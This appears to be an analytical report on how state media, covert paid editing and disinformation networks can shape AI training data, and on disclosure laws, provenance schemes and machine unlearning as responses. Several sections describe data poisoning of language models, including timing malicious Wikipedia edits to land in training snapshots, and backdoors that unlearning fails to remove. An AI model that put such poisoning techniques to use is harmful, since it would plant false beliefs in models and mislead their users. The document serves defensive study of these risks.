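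All of these experiments added text, while the furniture company's employee deleted some. A deletion gives the model nothing to learn, so it matters only if the rest of the training data hardly mentions the recall. In that case, the model may never learn that the recall happened. Nobody seems to have tested this, although deleting criticism is among the most common things hidden paid editors do.

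### State media in training data

The strongest evidence that interested parties already influence models in use comes from government media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, reports six linked studies, five of them on China. The researchers collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed Chinese government scripts and about 199,000 more from an app that teaches the thought of President Xi Jinping.

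A search for long stretches of the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set drawn largely from the web, found about 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the total. That is about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread to other websites, so a developer who filtered by publisher would miss them. Something similar happened on a small scale when volunteers copied BP's drafts into Wikipedia and the page history credited the volunteers.

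To test whether such text changes answers, the researchers trained Llama 2, an open model with little Chinese in its original data, on additional Chinese documents. They compared scripted news with other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and with a random sample of Chinese web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. The other two sets had weaker effects.

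When asked, for example, whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. The comparison with other news matters because Chinese text may be more favorable to China for many reasons besides government scripts.

Researchers cannot retrain commercial models in this way, so the team asked them the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine assistants, who did not know which answer was which, judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they were split about evenly. In a wider comparison of 37 countries, models tended to give more favourable answers about a government in its country's own language if that country's press was less free.

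The evidence on commercial models is indirect, because companies do not publish their training data and no one can test a version of GPT trained without state media. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies alone has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence best explains all six together. That seems reasonable, particularly since the retraining test shows cause and effect in at least one model. Messing, one of the team, later repeated several of the tests on current models. These models still gave more pro-government answers in Chinese, and they completed distinctive phrases from state media more often than the older models had.

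The researchers expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that few others use online. A public relations firm that changes a few English Wikipedia articles does none of these things. In small languages, though, much less text may be enough. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collects 118 million state media articles, reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur. The Woodard campaign put an article into the Wikipedia of every small language it could, and in some of those languages a single article must be a noticeable share of all the text online.

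### The dispute over the Pravda network

Pravda is a network of some 150 pro-Kremlin websites. It publishes little original material and mostly republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, warned that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots rather than human readers, and called this "LLM grooming".

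The following month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit that seemed to confirm the warning. NewsGuard questioned ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread, according to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI. Gizmodo reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33.55% of their responses, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%. Seven of the ten cited specific Pravda articles.

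Gizmodo also wrote that the network's 3.6 million articles from 2024 were now incorporated into the models, but the audit does not show this. When a chatbot links to a particular article, it most likely found it through a search. NewsGuard's figures combine answers from memory with answers from retrieval, so we cannot tell from them how much any model had learned from Pravda in training. NewsGuard also chose claims that the network was already promoting, so the 33.55% figure does not apply to chatbots' answers about Russia in general.

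Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) also dispute the explanation in *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, an appendix to their audit. They attribute chatbots' references to Pravda to data voids, subjects that reliable sources have covered very little. A search on such a subject may turn up a Kremlin-linked site because hardly anyone else has written about it. They recommend more trustworthy coverage of neglected issues and warn against overstating the threat of manipulation. They also call their audit preliminary and narrow.

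The two explanations are compatible. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps, whether or not anybody planned it. But if data voids are the main problem, a false claim on a well-covered subject should have much less effect than one on an obscure subject.

DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), an investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, found that Wikipedia contributors had regularly cited the Pravda network's sites as sources. These citations could bring material from RT and other sanctioned outlets into Wikipedia. The contributors may have had no hidden interest, since many may not have known what the sites were.

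Other websites have also treated the network's articles as credible. ISD, which researches extremism and disinformation, found pages on 919 sites that linked to the network between July 2024 and July 2025. Just over 80% of the citations it reviewed treated the articles as credible, and less than 5% properly explained that they belonged to a Russia-aligned operation. These figures do not measure how many false statements the pages contained or whether any model learned them.

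There is now direct evidence that Pravda's pages are available for training. In November 2024 Common Crawl held 37 pages from the network's English-language site, and a year later it held about 40,000. DFRLab is too confident in expecting these to skew future models "almost certainly", because a single monthly crawl covers roughly two billion pages. Even if all 40,000 were in one crawl, they would make up 0.002% of it, and filters would remove some. They could still matter on a subject that few other pages cover. The lab could not test this, because most of the articles appeared after December 2023, when its test model's knowledge ends.

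### Has anyone traced a paid edit into a model?

*Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) is the closest study. It examined 125 edits by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, unpaid campaigners who add sourced material on animal welfare to articles about restaurants, supermarkets and politicians. The researchers wanted to know which texts a model draws on when it answers questions about animal welfare.

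One of the researchers' methods estimates how much each training passage improves a model's predictions on a given question. They trained a small Llama model on 118 passages from the campaign and 118 random passages from Wikipedia, and repeated this five times with the passages in a different order. On questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential passages all came from the campaign every time. On other questions about the same companies and politicians, only four to six of the ten did, which is about what chance would produce.

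The researchers also trained one model on the campaign's passages alone and another on the random ones. The first model was 32% better at predicting text about animal welfare. Passages with specific dates and commitments tended to have the most influence, while brief statements of a politician's position had little.

This shows that a model can learn from text that campaigners added to Wikipedia, as most people would have expected, but not that the campaigners' slant had any effect. The random passages were not about animal welfare, so any text on the subject might have had the same effect. The researchers say that a future study should compare the edits with other text about animal welfare. They also measured how well the models predicted text, not how a chatbot answered questions.

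Brazilek and colleagues go further and argue that the edits have already shaped the largest commercial models. They calculate that the effect would be only two to five times weaker there than in their experiments, because developers include Wikipedia more than once in training data and other websites cover the same facts. But they don't account for the fact that the campaign's passages made up half of the documents in their main experiment and would be a minute fraction of the trillions of tokens behind a commercial model. The researchers are affiliated with animal welfare organisations, and they disclose that one of them belongs to the group that made the edits.

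No published study appears to have traced a paid wiki edit, disclosed or not, through training to a model's answers. Researchers could now run that experiment with an open model. They could take articles that volunteers know a paid network altered, such as the one on AGRA, and train two versions of the model on data that differ only in whether those articles include the network's changes. They would then ask both versions whether AGRA met its goals. Distinguishing a small effect from chance would take many articles and several training runs of each version, which would make the study expensive. Outsiders couldn't run this experiment on a commercial model because they don't know which version of each article the developer used.

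## What must AI developers disclose about training data?

Most developers keep the details of their training data private, but two recent laws require them to publish some information about it. The rule in the European Union's AI Act took effect in August 2025, and California's AB 2013 has been in force since January 2026. Both laws deal mainly with copyright and privacy. Neither requires developers to say who paid to have the text written, which a Wikipedia volunteer would want to know about a suspicious edit.

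### The European Union's template

The AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Each provider must publish a summary of its training content by filling in a form from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers every stage of training. It does not cover retrieval, unless the model also learns from the pages it looks up. The level of detail depends on where the data came from:

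| Kind of data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| All training text | Total size, in one of three ranges; types of content; languages; latest collection date |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" one; a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known; otherwise a general description |
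| Pages the developer collected from the web | Names and behaviour of the collecting software, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Users' data | Whether the developer used any, and which products it came from |
| AI-generated data | Names of the models that produced it, if they are on the market; some information about any others |

Smaller companies may list fewer domain names. A provider that trains its model further must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data would change it significantly.

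The size ranges are very broad. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one model in it could have been trained on 10,000 times as much text as another. Open Future, a European think tank, had proposed exact figures. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it welcomes the Commission's categories but complains that much of the detail has gone.

Wikipedia can easily be left off the list of named datasets, because a public dataset counts as "large" only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used. English Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supplied 3.7 billion tokens to OLMo 2. That amount would exceed 3% only if the developer used less than about 123 billion tokens of public text (3.7 ÷ 0.03), and large models train on trillions. A developer would probably have to list Wikipedia's domain if it collected the pages with its own software,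 but not if it downloaded the ready-made snapshot.

A researcher tracing a hidden edit needs the date of the dataset snapshot more than the dataset's name. With the date, the researcher could check the furniture company's article in Wikipedia's public history and see whether the sentence about the recall was missing when the developer's copy was made. The template calls for collection dates in several places, but a name and a link are enough for a large public dataset. The link would provide the date only if it led to a dated snapshot rather than Wikipedia's general download page.

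Developers are allowed to disclose the least about data they license. The Commission's reason is that rightsholders already know about the licensing agreements because they are parties to them. This makes sense for copyright, but not for readers worried about hidden interests. If a drug industry association licensed its library of articles to a developer, the developer would only have to tick "yes" and "text" in the public summary.

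### How developers have complied in Europe

The European Commission's AI Office could not enforce the rule until August 2, 2026, a year after it took effect. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. The AI Office can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether the developer used any particular work.

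The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and later. It did not change the date for training summaries, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*. The Commission still listed the template among its guidance when it announced the start of enforcement in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

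*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search had found only five public summaries of training data by January 12, 2026, none of them from a major provider. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of the researchers work, has kept counting. It had found 39 by August 7 and, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*, 80 by early December, with 46 models apparently still missing one. Some of the growth came from summaries that were not due until 2027, which Microsoft published for old models such as Phi-1 and Phi-2.

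AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) grades each summary for transparency (whether it is clear and complete) and usefulness (whether people could act on it). Pleias, which makes open models, received A+ for both on one of its summaries. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 each received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro received a C+ and a C. The grades are the judgement of a lab that wants fuller disclosure, but some of its complaints are easy to check. The lab reports that most developers named Common Crawl without saying which version they had used. No developer had listed the sites it crawled, although the template explicitly asks for them.

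The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they complied with EU copyright rules. It wrote to companies that had not published the training-data form or had not answered its informal questions. A company that keeps ignoring formal requests can be fined for that alone, so not responding is riskier than it was in January. The requests may do less about vague summaries that companies have already published.

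### California's AB 2013

California's law applies to generative AI systems that people in the state can use. Developers must post on their websites a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and type of data points, how the developer cleaned the data, and when the data were collected. A developer must also state whether it bought or licensed any of the data, and whether the data include copyrighted material, personal information or AI-generated text.

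The reference to owners comes closer to recording an interest than anything in the EU template. But a dataset's owner is often not the person who paid for its contents. The owner of a collection of news articles, for instance, may not know which of them began as press releases.

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, reports that OpenAI's summary under the law lists publicly available internet sources, datasets licensed from third parties, synthetic data, and data from human labellers and users. That description would fit almost any large language model. Orr calls early compliance with the two laws "broad and vague" at best and compares the published statements to "transparency theater", a phrase from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek.

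Orr also argues that a complete list of datasets would not be enough, because it would not explain why a developer chose them. This matters for conflicts of interest because the list would look the same whether a developer included a supplier's articles because they are good or because the supplier is also an investor or a large customer.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block AB 2013 two days before the end of 2025. In its lawsuit, xAI calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that the law violates the US Constitution by taking its property without compensation and forcing it to speak. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win (PPC Land, 2026).

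xAI appealed. California replied that the law regulates only commercial speech and gives consumers facts that help them choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The appeal court heard the case on November 18 and had published no decision ten days later (Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, gives both dates). AB 2013 therefore remains in force for now. Lawfare points out that the ruling may affect other AI transparency laws too, because it could decide how strictly courts examine them.

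### Transparency scores fell in 2025

Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere publish an annual index that scores AI companies on what they disclose. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025), companies averaged 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Training data was among the topics on which they disclosed least. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies tended to score poorly on both how they acquire data and what the data contain, and that data scores were also poor in 2023 and 2024.

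The fall in the average doesn't prove that every company became more secretive, because the 2025 edition added questions about data acquisition and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Some companies did publish less, though. Stanford HAI notes that Meta released no technical report for its flagship Llama 4 model. The index also came out before AB 2013 took effect and before the EU could fine anyone, so the next edition will be a better test of the two laws.

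### Four voluntary schemes

Researchers and companies had designed their own ways to document data before either law took effect. The best known is *Datasheets for Datasets*, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues first proposed in 2018. A datasheet is a list of questions that the makers of a dataset answer about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and who maintains it. The questions include who created the dataset, on whose behalf, and who funded it. The answers to these are close to what Wikimedia's terms require paid editors to disclose, which includes their employer and client.

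The Data Provenance Initiative, an outside group of volunteer researchers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets, tracing each one's sources, creators and licence. It found that on popular hosting sites more than 70% of licences were missing and more than half of the recorded ones were wrong. Licences are public, and nobody has much reason to hide them. If dataset makers record even licences this badly, a funding label would need checking too.

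The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, published provenance standards in 2024 for businesses that exchange data. Its standard label gives the organisation that issued a dataset, where and when the data originated, how they were produced, and what the licence allows. A bank that buys customer data could check the label to see whether it may lawfully use them. The issuer is responsible for the dataset but may not be the organisation that paid to produce it.

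C2PA, a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, designed content credentials for individual files such as photographs. The software that makes or edits a file records what it did and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It then signs the record with a digital certificate. Anyone can check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since.

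Content credentials are much harder to fake than a line on a user page, but a signature that shows where a file came from doesn't show whose interests it serves. Portland's contractor could have signed every edit to the AGRA article without mentioning a client. Credentials are also less established for text than for images. The Chinese news outlet Yicai reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had extended its use of credentials to audio and planned to cover text as the standards matured. Even with credentials for text, a developer that converts web pages to plain text would have to take care to keep them.

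### Do any of the schemes record a stake?

| Scheme | Source, licence and date | Who paid or had a stake |
|---|---|---|
| Wikimedia's terms of use | Page history gives account and date; one licence covers the text | Yes, for paid edits: employer, client, affiliation and intended beneficiary |
| EU template | Main sources and some dates; little on licensed data | No |
| AB 2013 | Sources or owners, whether bought or licensed, collection dates | Sometimes the dataset's owner; not who paid for its contents |
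| Datasheets for Datasets | All three | Yes, for the dataset as a whole: its creators and funder |
| Data Provenance Initiative | Sources, creators and licence | Creators, but not their clients |
| Data & Trust Alliance | All three | The issuer only |
| C2PA content credentials | Signer, editing history and usually the time | Not required |

Only datasheets and Wikimedia's terms specifically call for disclosure about money, and datasheets cover whole datasets while Wikimedia's terms cover individual edits. A datasheet for a Wikipedia snapshot would accurately report that volunteers wrote most of the text and that donations pay for the servers, but it would not show that a contractor for a public relations firm had removed a section from one of the articles. Wikimedia's terms required the contractor to disclose the payment for that edit, but the contractor ignored them.

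Asking who funded a dataset suits one commissioned as a whole, such as a set of medical conversations paid for by a drug company. Asking about contributors' employers, clients and affiliations suits a collection such as Wikipedia, where millions of people contribute and only a few have a client. The laws require little disclosure of either, and they require the fewest details about licensed and private datasets, where a developer is most likely to know who was paid.

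*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists several other details that developers could disclose about how they obtain data, including their vendors, their contracts with data providers, and how they paid the people who collected and labelled the data. The paper links many other kinds of disclosure to AB 2013, the AI Act or European privacy law, but cites no law for these three. If developers named their vendors, journalists could question those vendors, though the names alone would not reveal every interest.

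### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

A hidden interest can also affect the tests that people use to judge a model. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard test) of very hard mathematics problems. The problems had to be new and unpublished so that their answers could not already be in a model's training data. Leading models at the time solved less than 2% of them.

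The following month OpenAI unveiled a model called o3 that solved just over 25% of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI revealed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and it did not yet explain that OpenAI also owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions. More than 60 mathematicians had helped to write the problems. According to a post by an Epoch AI contractor on the forum LessWrong, they did not know of OpenAI's involvement (The Decoder summarises the post). Fortune (2025) reports that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised afterwards.

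Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's role, which it requested before the November announcement and received only shortly before OpenAI unveiled o3.

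The contract explains only some of the secrecy. Epoch AI says it was free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, but many were never told. Even without the company's name, that notice would have let them ask who the sponsor was and decide whether to help, and some might have declined.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to. The disclosure failed because people who read about the 25% result in December could not take OpenAI's access into account. They were in the same position as readers of an article that its subject has edited without telling them. The article may be accurate, but readers have reason to check it.

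As a safeguard, Epoch AI said it was finalising a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If a model did much better on the other 250, that would suggest it had learned from the solutions. But 50 problems can reveal only a large difference. For a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, the standard error of the gap between the two scores is

√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/50 + 1/250)) ≈ 0.067

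or nearly 7 percentage points. A gap would have to exceed about 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The set was also unfinished when Epoch AI described it, which was after OpenAI had announced o3's score.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish both without being asked. This goes further than either law. The EU template covers only data used in training, so it would not have required OpenAI to mention a test set. A datasheet would have included a question about funding, which Epoch AI could not have answered in full without OpenAI's permission. A rule like Wikimedia's would have required each mathematician to name Epoch AI and its client, which they could not have done without being told who the client was.

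### Why developers withhold detail

Companies that decline to say more usually cite trade secrets first. Choosing and mixing data takes skill and money, and a competitor could copy a published mix. In its lawsuit, xAI describes its datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public". The European Commission accepts part of this argument, and its template does not require companies to disclose the exact mix of sources.

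*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, objects that much of the information xAI wants to keep secret came from other people. That is a fair point about ownership, though a list of other people's works can still be commercially valuable. A better reply is that developers can disclose interests in their data without revealing their training methods. A competitor who read that a drug company paid for a dataset would learn almost nothing about how to filter web pages or how often to repeat Wikipedia. A supplier's name may sometimes be sensitive, but naming its industry would usually be enough to warn readers.

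The risk of being sued may matter more in practice. Orr writes that copyright lawsuits have encouraged developers to be secretive about training data, since a detailed list can serve as evidence. Courts can demand the information anyway. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a hearing in which copyright plaintiffs said that Meta had identified only nine magazine issues, from a 17-year span, as training material. The judge said the likelihood that Meta had used only those nine "seems rather fanciful to me".

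A company's fear of lawsuits is understandable, but it doesn't give the public a reason to accept the company's silence. It does create a problem that Wikipedia's volunteers would recognise. A developer that names its sources invites lawsuits and critical articles, while one that writes "publicly available internet data" attracts much less trouble. Unless regulators act against vague summaries, the most open developers will face most of the lawsuits and criticism.

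Disclosing some details poses a greater security risk than disclosing others. If a developer announced its next snapshot date and exact filters, an attacker could more easily time a malicious edit, the attack that Carlini and colleagues studied. But publishing the date after training gives an attacker no way to change that model's data. It might help them guess which sources the next model will use, though it is already widely known that developers use Wikipedia.

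Outsiders can't easily check what developers publish. Questioning a model cannot reveal everything in its training data, and Shen and colleagues note that it also cannot show whether a company accurately reported its data workers' pay. Complaints may have to come from people who know the facts, as they did when the Epoch AI contractor wrote about FrontierMath. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, which might help expose a false summary. But no law requires developers to make a statement about funding that a whistleblower could show to be false.

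Developers often don't know whose interests shaped their training data, which is the hardest objection to a rule requiring them to disclose those interests. With two billion web pages, nobody can ask each author who paid them, and a blank field wouldn't show that an author was independent. But a developer does know which datasets it bought, who supplied them, and what it commissioned. It can also usually find out whether a supplier was working for someone else by asking before it signs the contract.

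## Which wiki practices could AI developers adopt?

AI developers could borrow six practices from wikis, including asking suppliers whom they work for. Published work supports some of these as ways to protect training data. The rest are inferences from what happened on wikis, and nobody appears to have tested them on a training set.

| Practice | Basis for using it on training data |
|---|---|
| Keep revision and contributor records | Wikimedia Enterprise encourages reusers to keep the revision; listing every contributor is an inference |
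| Wait before using new edits | Carlini and colleagues recommend it against vandalism |
| Remove the contributions of banned accounts | Inference |
| Have suppliers declare employer, client and affiliation | Inference |
| Extend that duty to subcontractors | Inference |
| Give outside investigators access | Carlini and colleagues recommend openness about what datasets contain; access to look for hidden interests is an inference |

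### Keep revision and contributor records

A wiki's page history lets people reconstruct an edit long afterwards. Three years after Jppcap made 26 edits to the Theranos article, Newslinger could still count them.

Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face* explains that developers usually download a copy of Wikipedia's database and flatten it to text, which loses the editor, licence and date of the latest revision. Oumi, a platform for training models, documents a Wikipedia dataset with only four fields per article: an ID, a web address, a title and the text.

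Newer datasets keep more information about an article's revision history. FineWiki, from the AI company Hugging Face, identifies the exact revision. The fields shown on cnb.cool for its "10th Tank Corps" record include a page number, revision number 1167219203 and a date in July 2023, but not a contributor. Wikimedia Enterprise's free dataset, which it updated in May 2026, does include details about the editor and covers 7.6 million English and 2.87 million French articles.

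However, those details describe only whoever made the latest revision. If a volunteer fixes a comma after a paid editor deletes a paragraph, the dataset lists only the volunteer. To list everyone who worked on the article, a developer would have to look up the page's earlier history by revision number and copy the account names, dates and edit summaries. This is best done straight away, because the public can no longer see an article's history after administrators delete it.

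At 50 bytes per article, revision numbers and dates for all 7.6 million English articles would take only about 380 megabytes. A full list of contributors would take more. Keeping the record through every later step is harder than storing it. For example, when software discards a near-duplicate, it should note where the discarded copy came from.

A developer who saw the pseudonymous account name "Jppcap" in 2016 could not have told from it who was paying. But once The Wall Street Journal connected the account with Status Labs in 2019, a developer with contributor records could have searched for every article edited from that account.

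### One article from snapshot to training set

Suppose the furniture company's employee deletes the sentence about the recall on March 10, 2021, and a developer uses the English Wikipedia snapshot from April 1. With invented details, the developer's record for the article might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | English Wikipedia, page 7120455 |
| Snapshot | April 1, 2021 |
| Latest revision | March 25, 2021, by a volunteer who fixed a comma |
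| Earlier contributors | 38 accounts, including the employee's |
| The employee's edit | March 10, 2021; one sentence deleted; summary "tidying" |
| Declared interests | None |
| Processing | Markup and references removed; passed all filters |
| Use | Six training passes; Model A |

The first three rows could come from an existing dataset. The developer would have to copy the next three from the page history and any declarations on user and talk pages, and its own software would have to write the last two.

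At this stage, nothing in the record looks suspicious, since the employee declared nothing and "tidying" is an ordinary summary. But the developer can see from the record which version Model A learned from, and if a problem is discovered later, can check whether the sentence was missing from that version.

### Wait before using new edits

On English Wikipedia, about half of the reverts that Carlini and colleagues studied came within five minutes of the edit, and 90% came within a day. They therefore propose a holding period:

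1. Copy the articles.
2. Hold the copy for at least a day.
3. Apply the corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime.
4. Release the finished snapshot.

Lengthening the hold from five minutes to one day would cut the share of vandalism that gets through from about 50% to 10%. In the third step, developers accept corrections only from trusted editors, because an attacker could otherwise use the holding period to delete good text.

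Carlini and colleagues also suggest copying the articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker can't predict when a particular article will be copied. Volunteers take about 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so a randomly timed malicious edit would miss the snapshot on roughly 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24).

A day's delay makes almost no difference to training, which takes weeks and often uses snapshots that are years old. Using an old snapshot doesn't replace waiting, though, because nobody applies later corrections to it. NVIDIA's data-preparation tool takes the latest available snapshot unless the developer chooses another. Delay matters more in retrieval, because a chatbot that waits a day can't answer questions about this morning's news.

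Waiting does very little against covert paid editing. If a volunteer restores the recall sentence on January 15, 2025, the deletion will have lasted 1,407 days. A 30-day hold would keep the deletion out of snapshots from only the last 30 of those days, or about 2% of the time. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge their defence is weaker on quiet articles, in languages with few moderators, and against changes that look valid to a reviewer. Developers should still wait, because it takes little effort and stops vandals who time their edits.

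### The signals Wikimedia already supplies

A developer could wait longer for articles that few people watch. Wikimedia Enterprise sends customers "credibility signals" with the text, which are facts about an article and its latest revision. Its *API Data Dictionary* lists the number of editors watching each page as one of these signals. According to Wikimedia Enterprise, others show how many edits the latest editor has made, when they started, whether they are an administrator, and whether the page is locked.

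Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* describes several signals that developers could use to screen articles. One counts the tags that volunteers have added to an English Wikipedia article to question its neutrality or ask for a citation. Another shows whether Wikipedia is hiding the article from search engines, which it does for a new article's first 90 days unless a volunteer reviews it sooner. Developers could leave these unreviewed articles out of their training data. This would not have caught the Orangemoody group's articles, because the group's sockpuppet accounts marked one another's articles as reviewed.

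The "revert risk" score is a model's estimate of the chance that somebody will undo the latest edit. In Wikimedia Enterprise's sample record for the article "2024 Summer Olympics", an editor with 1,632 edits had changed the article's summary panel and left a note about simplifying one cell. The model put the chance of a revert at 72%. A customer can accept such an edit or wait for the next revision.

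Revert risk is a vandalism score, so it might be low for a calm deletion like the furniture employee's. When bad edits are rare, many edits with high scores are also false alarms. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023), which presents a newer vandalism model, reports that the older system was biased against anonymous users. A developer who discarded text because of such a score could lose good work by people without accounts. In *What are Credibility Signals*, Wikimedia Enterprise warns that the signals are not filters, rankings or judgements of good and bad edits.

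Wikimedia keeps adding to these signals. A January 2026 Wikimedia Phabricator task, *Integrate revertrisk to wikidata*, extended the revert-risk scores to Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of structured facts. But there is no public evidence that any AI developer uses the signals to choose training data. Wikimedia Enterprise's January 2026 announcement of its partners doesn't mention them, though some partners may use them privately.

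### Remove the contributions of banned accounts

To follow Wikipedia's practice of undoing banned editors' work, a developer could download lists of blocked sockpuppets and search its contributor records for them. Raszewski and De Kock's public dataset of sockpuppet investigations would help because it gives the account name, article title and revision number for each edit. Matching revision numbers is exact, unlike guessing from writing style. But administrators can block the wrong person, and many sockpuppets belong to vandals or partisans who weren't paid to edit.

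Suppose administrators block the furniture employee's account on April 1, 2022, a year after the snapshot. The developer searches its records and finds the article, and then has several options:

| What the developer could do | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete the words the account wrote | Nothing changes, because the account added none |
| Drop the whole article | The dataset loses the good text and still lacks the recall |
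| Go back to the version before the edit | The sentence returns, but later improvements go |
| Download the newest version | The sentence is still missing, because no volunteer has restored it |
| Compare the versions and restore the sentence | The dataset is repaired |

Only the last option fully repairs the article, and it requires a person to judge the edit. That person could also tell Wikipedia's volunteers about it, who would otherwise not restore the sentence until January 2025.

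The time needed for checking depends on the size of the network. Checking the 210 articles in the Orangemoody case would take 35 hours at ten minutes each. The Wiki-PR case may have involved 12,000 articles, which would take 2,000 hours, or about a year's work for one person.

Automatically removing everything a blocked account wrote would take less work than checking it, but would also discard a lot of good text. The accounts in the Woodard campaign each made dozens of harmless edits to look like ordinary newcomers. A developer should therefore treat a block as a reason to check an account's work, and delete only what fails the check.

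### Why deleting the data doesn't change the model

Repairing the dataset helps only the models the developer trains afterwards. Training adjusts billions of weights slightly after each batch of text, so the article about the furniture company affected the same weights as countless other passages. No single weight holds the article, so nobody can simply take it out of Model A. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that deleting information from a model is not like deleting data from a database.

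Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of some training data without starting again. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue for a strict definition. If D is all the training data and F is the part to forget, the result should behave almost exactly like a model trained from scratch on the rest:

Unlearn(Train(D), F) ≈ Train(D without F)

Some researchers complain that many methods called unlearning do something easier than removing information, such as teaching a model to refuse certain questions. The model may still have the information, and people can often recover it by rephrasing the question, asking in another language or training the model a little more. Yoon and colleagues also report that existing unlearning methods often fail to remove the effects of data poisoning.

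Results from image-recognition models are more encouraging. *MUBox* (2025) reports that most of the methods it tested removed a backdoor while keeping the model accurate. Five methods did not, and results varied with the type of poisoning. These tests assumed that the model's owner had already identified the bad data.

A model's owner may have found only some of the poisoned data. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that even retraining from scratch then fails, because the new model learns the same behaviour from the poison left in the data. A partly uncovered network of paid editors, as Wiki-PR's was for months, could cause a similar problem.

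In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P. (2026) judged eleven unlearning methods for language models by four standards. A method should make the model forget the chosen data, preserve its other knowledge, hide from outsiders what it has forgotten, and give the developer evidence of the deletion. None met all four. The researchers' own add-on improved most scores, but it still uses the original model to draft answers and rejects drafts that seem to draw on the deleted data. By Yoon and colleagues' definition, that looks more like suppression than removal.

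A chatbot may also keep information outside its weights. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that tests of a model alone can't show that information has been removed from a system that also uses retrieval or memory, or that the information won't return in a later update.

Retraining without the bad data is still the cleanest way to remove it, though Bogen and colleagues describe retraining as often too expensive for today's largest models. Even a retrained model can generate material resembling what the developer removed.

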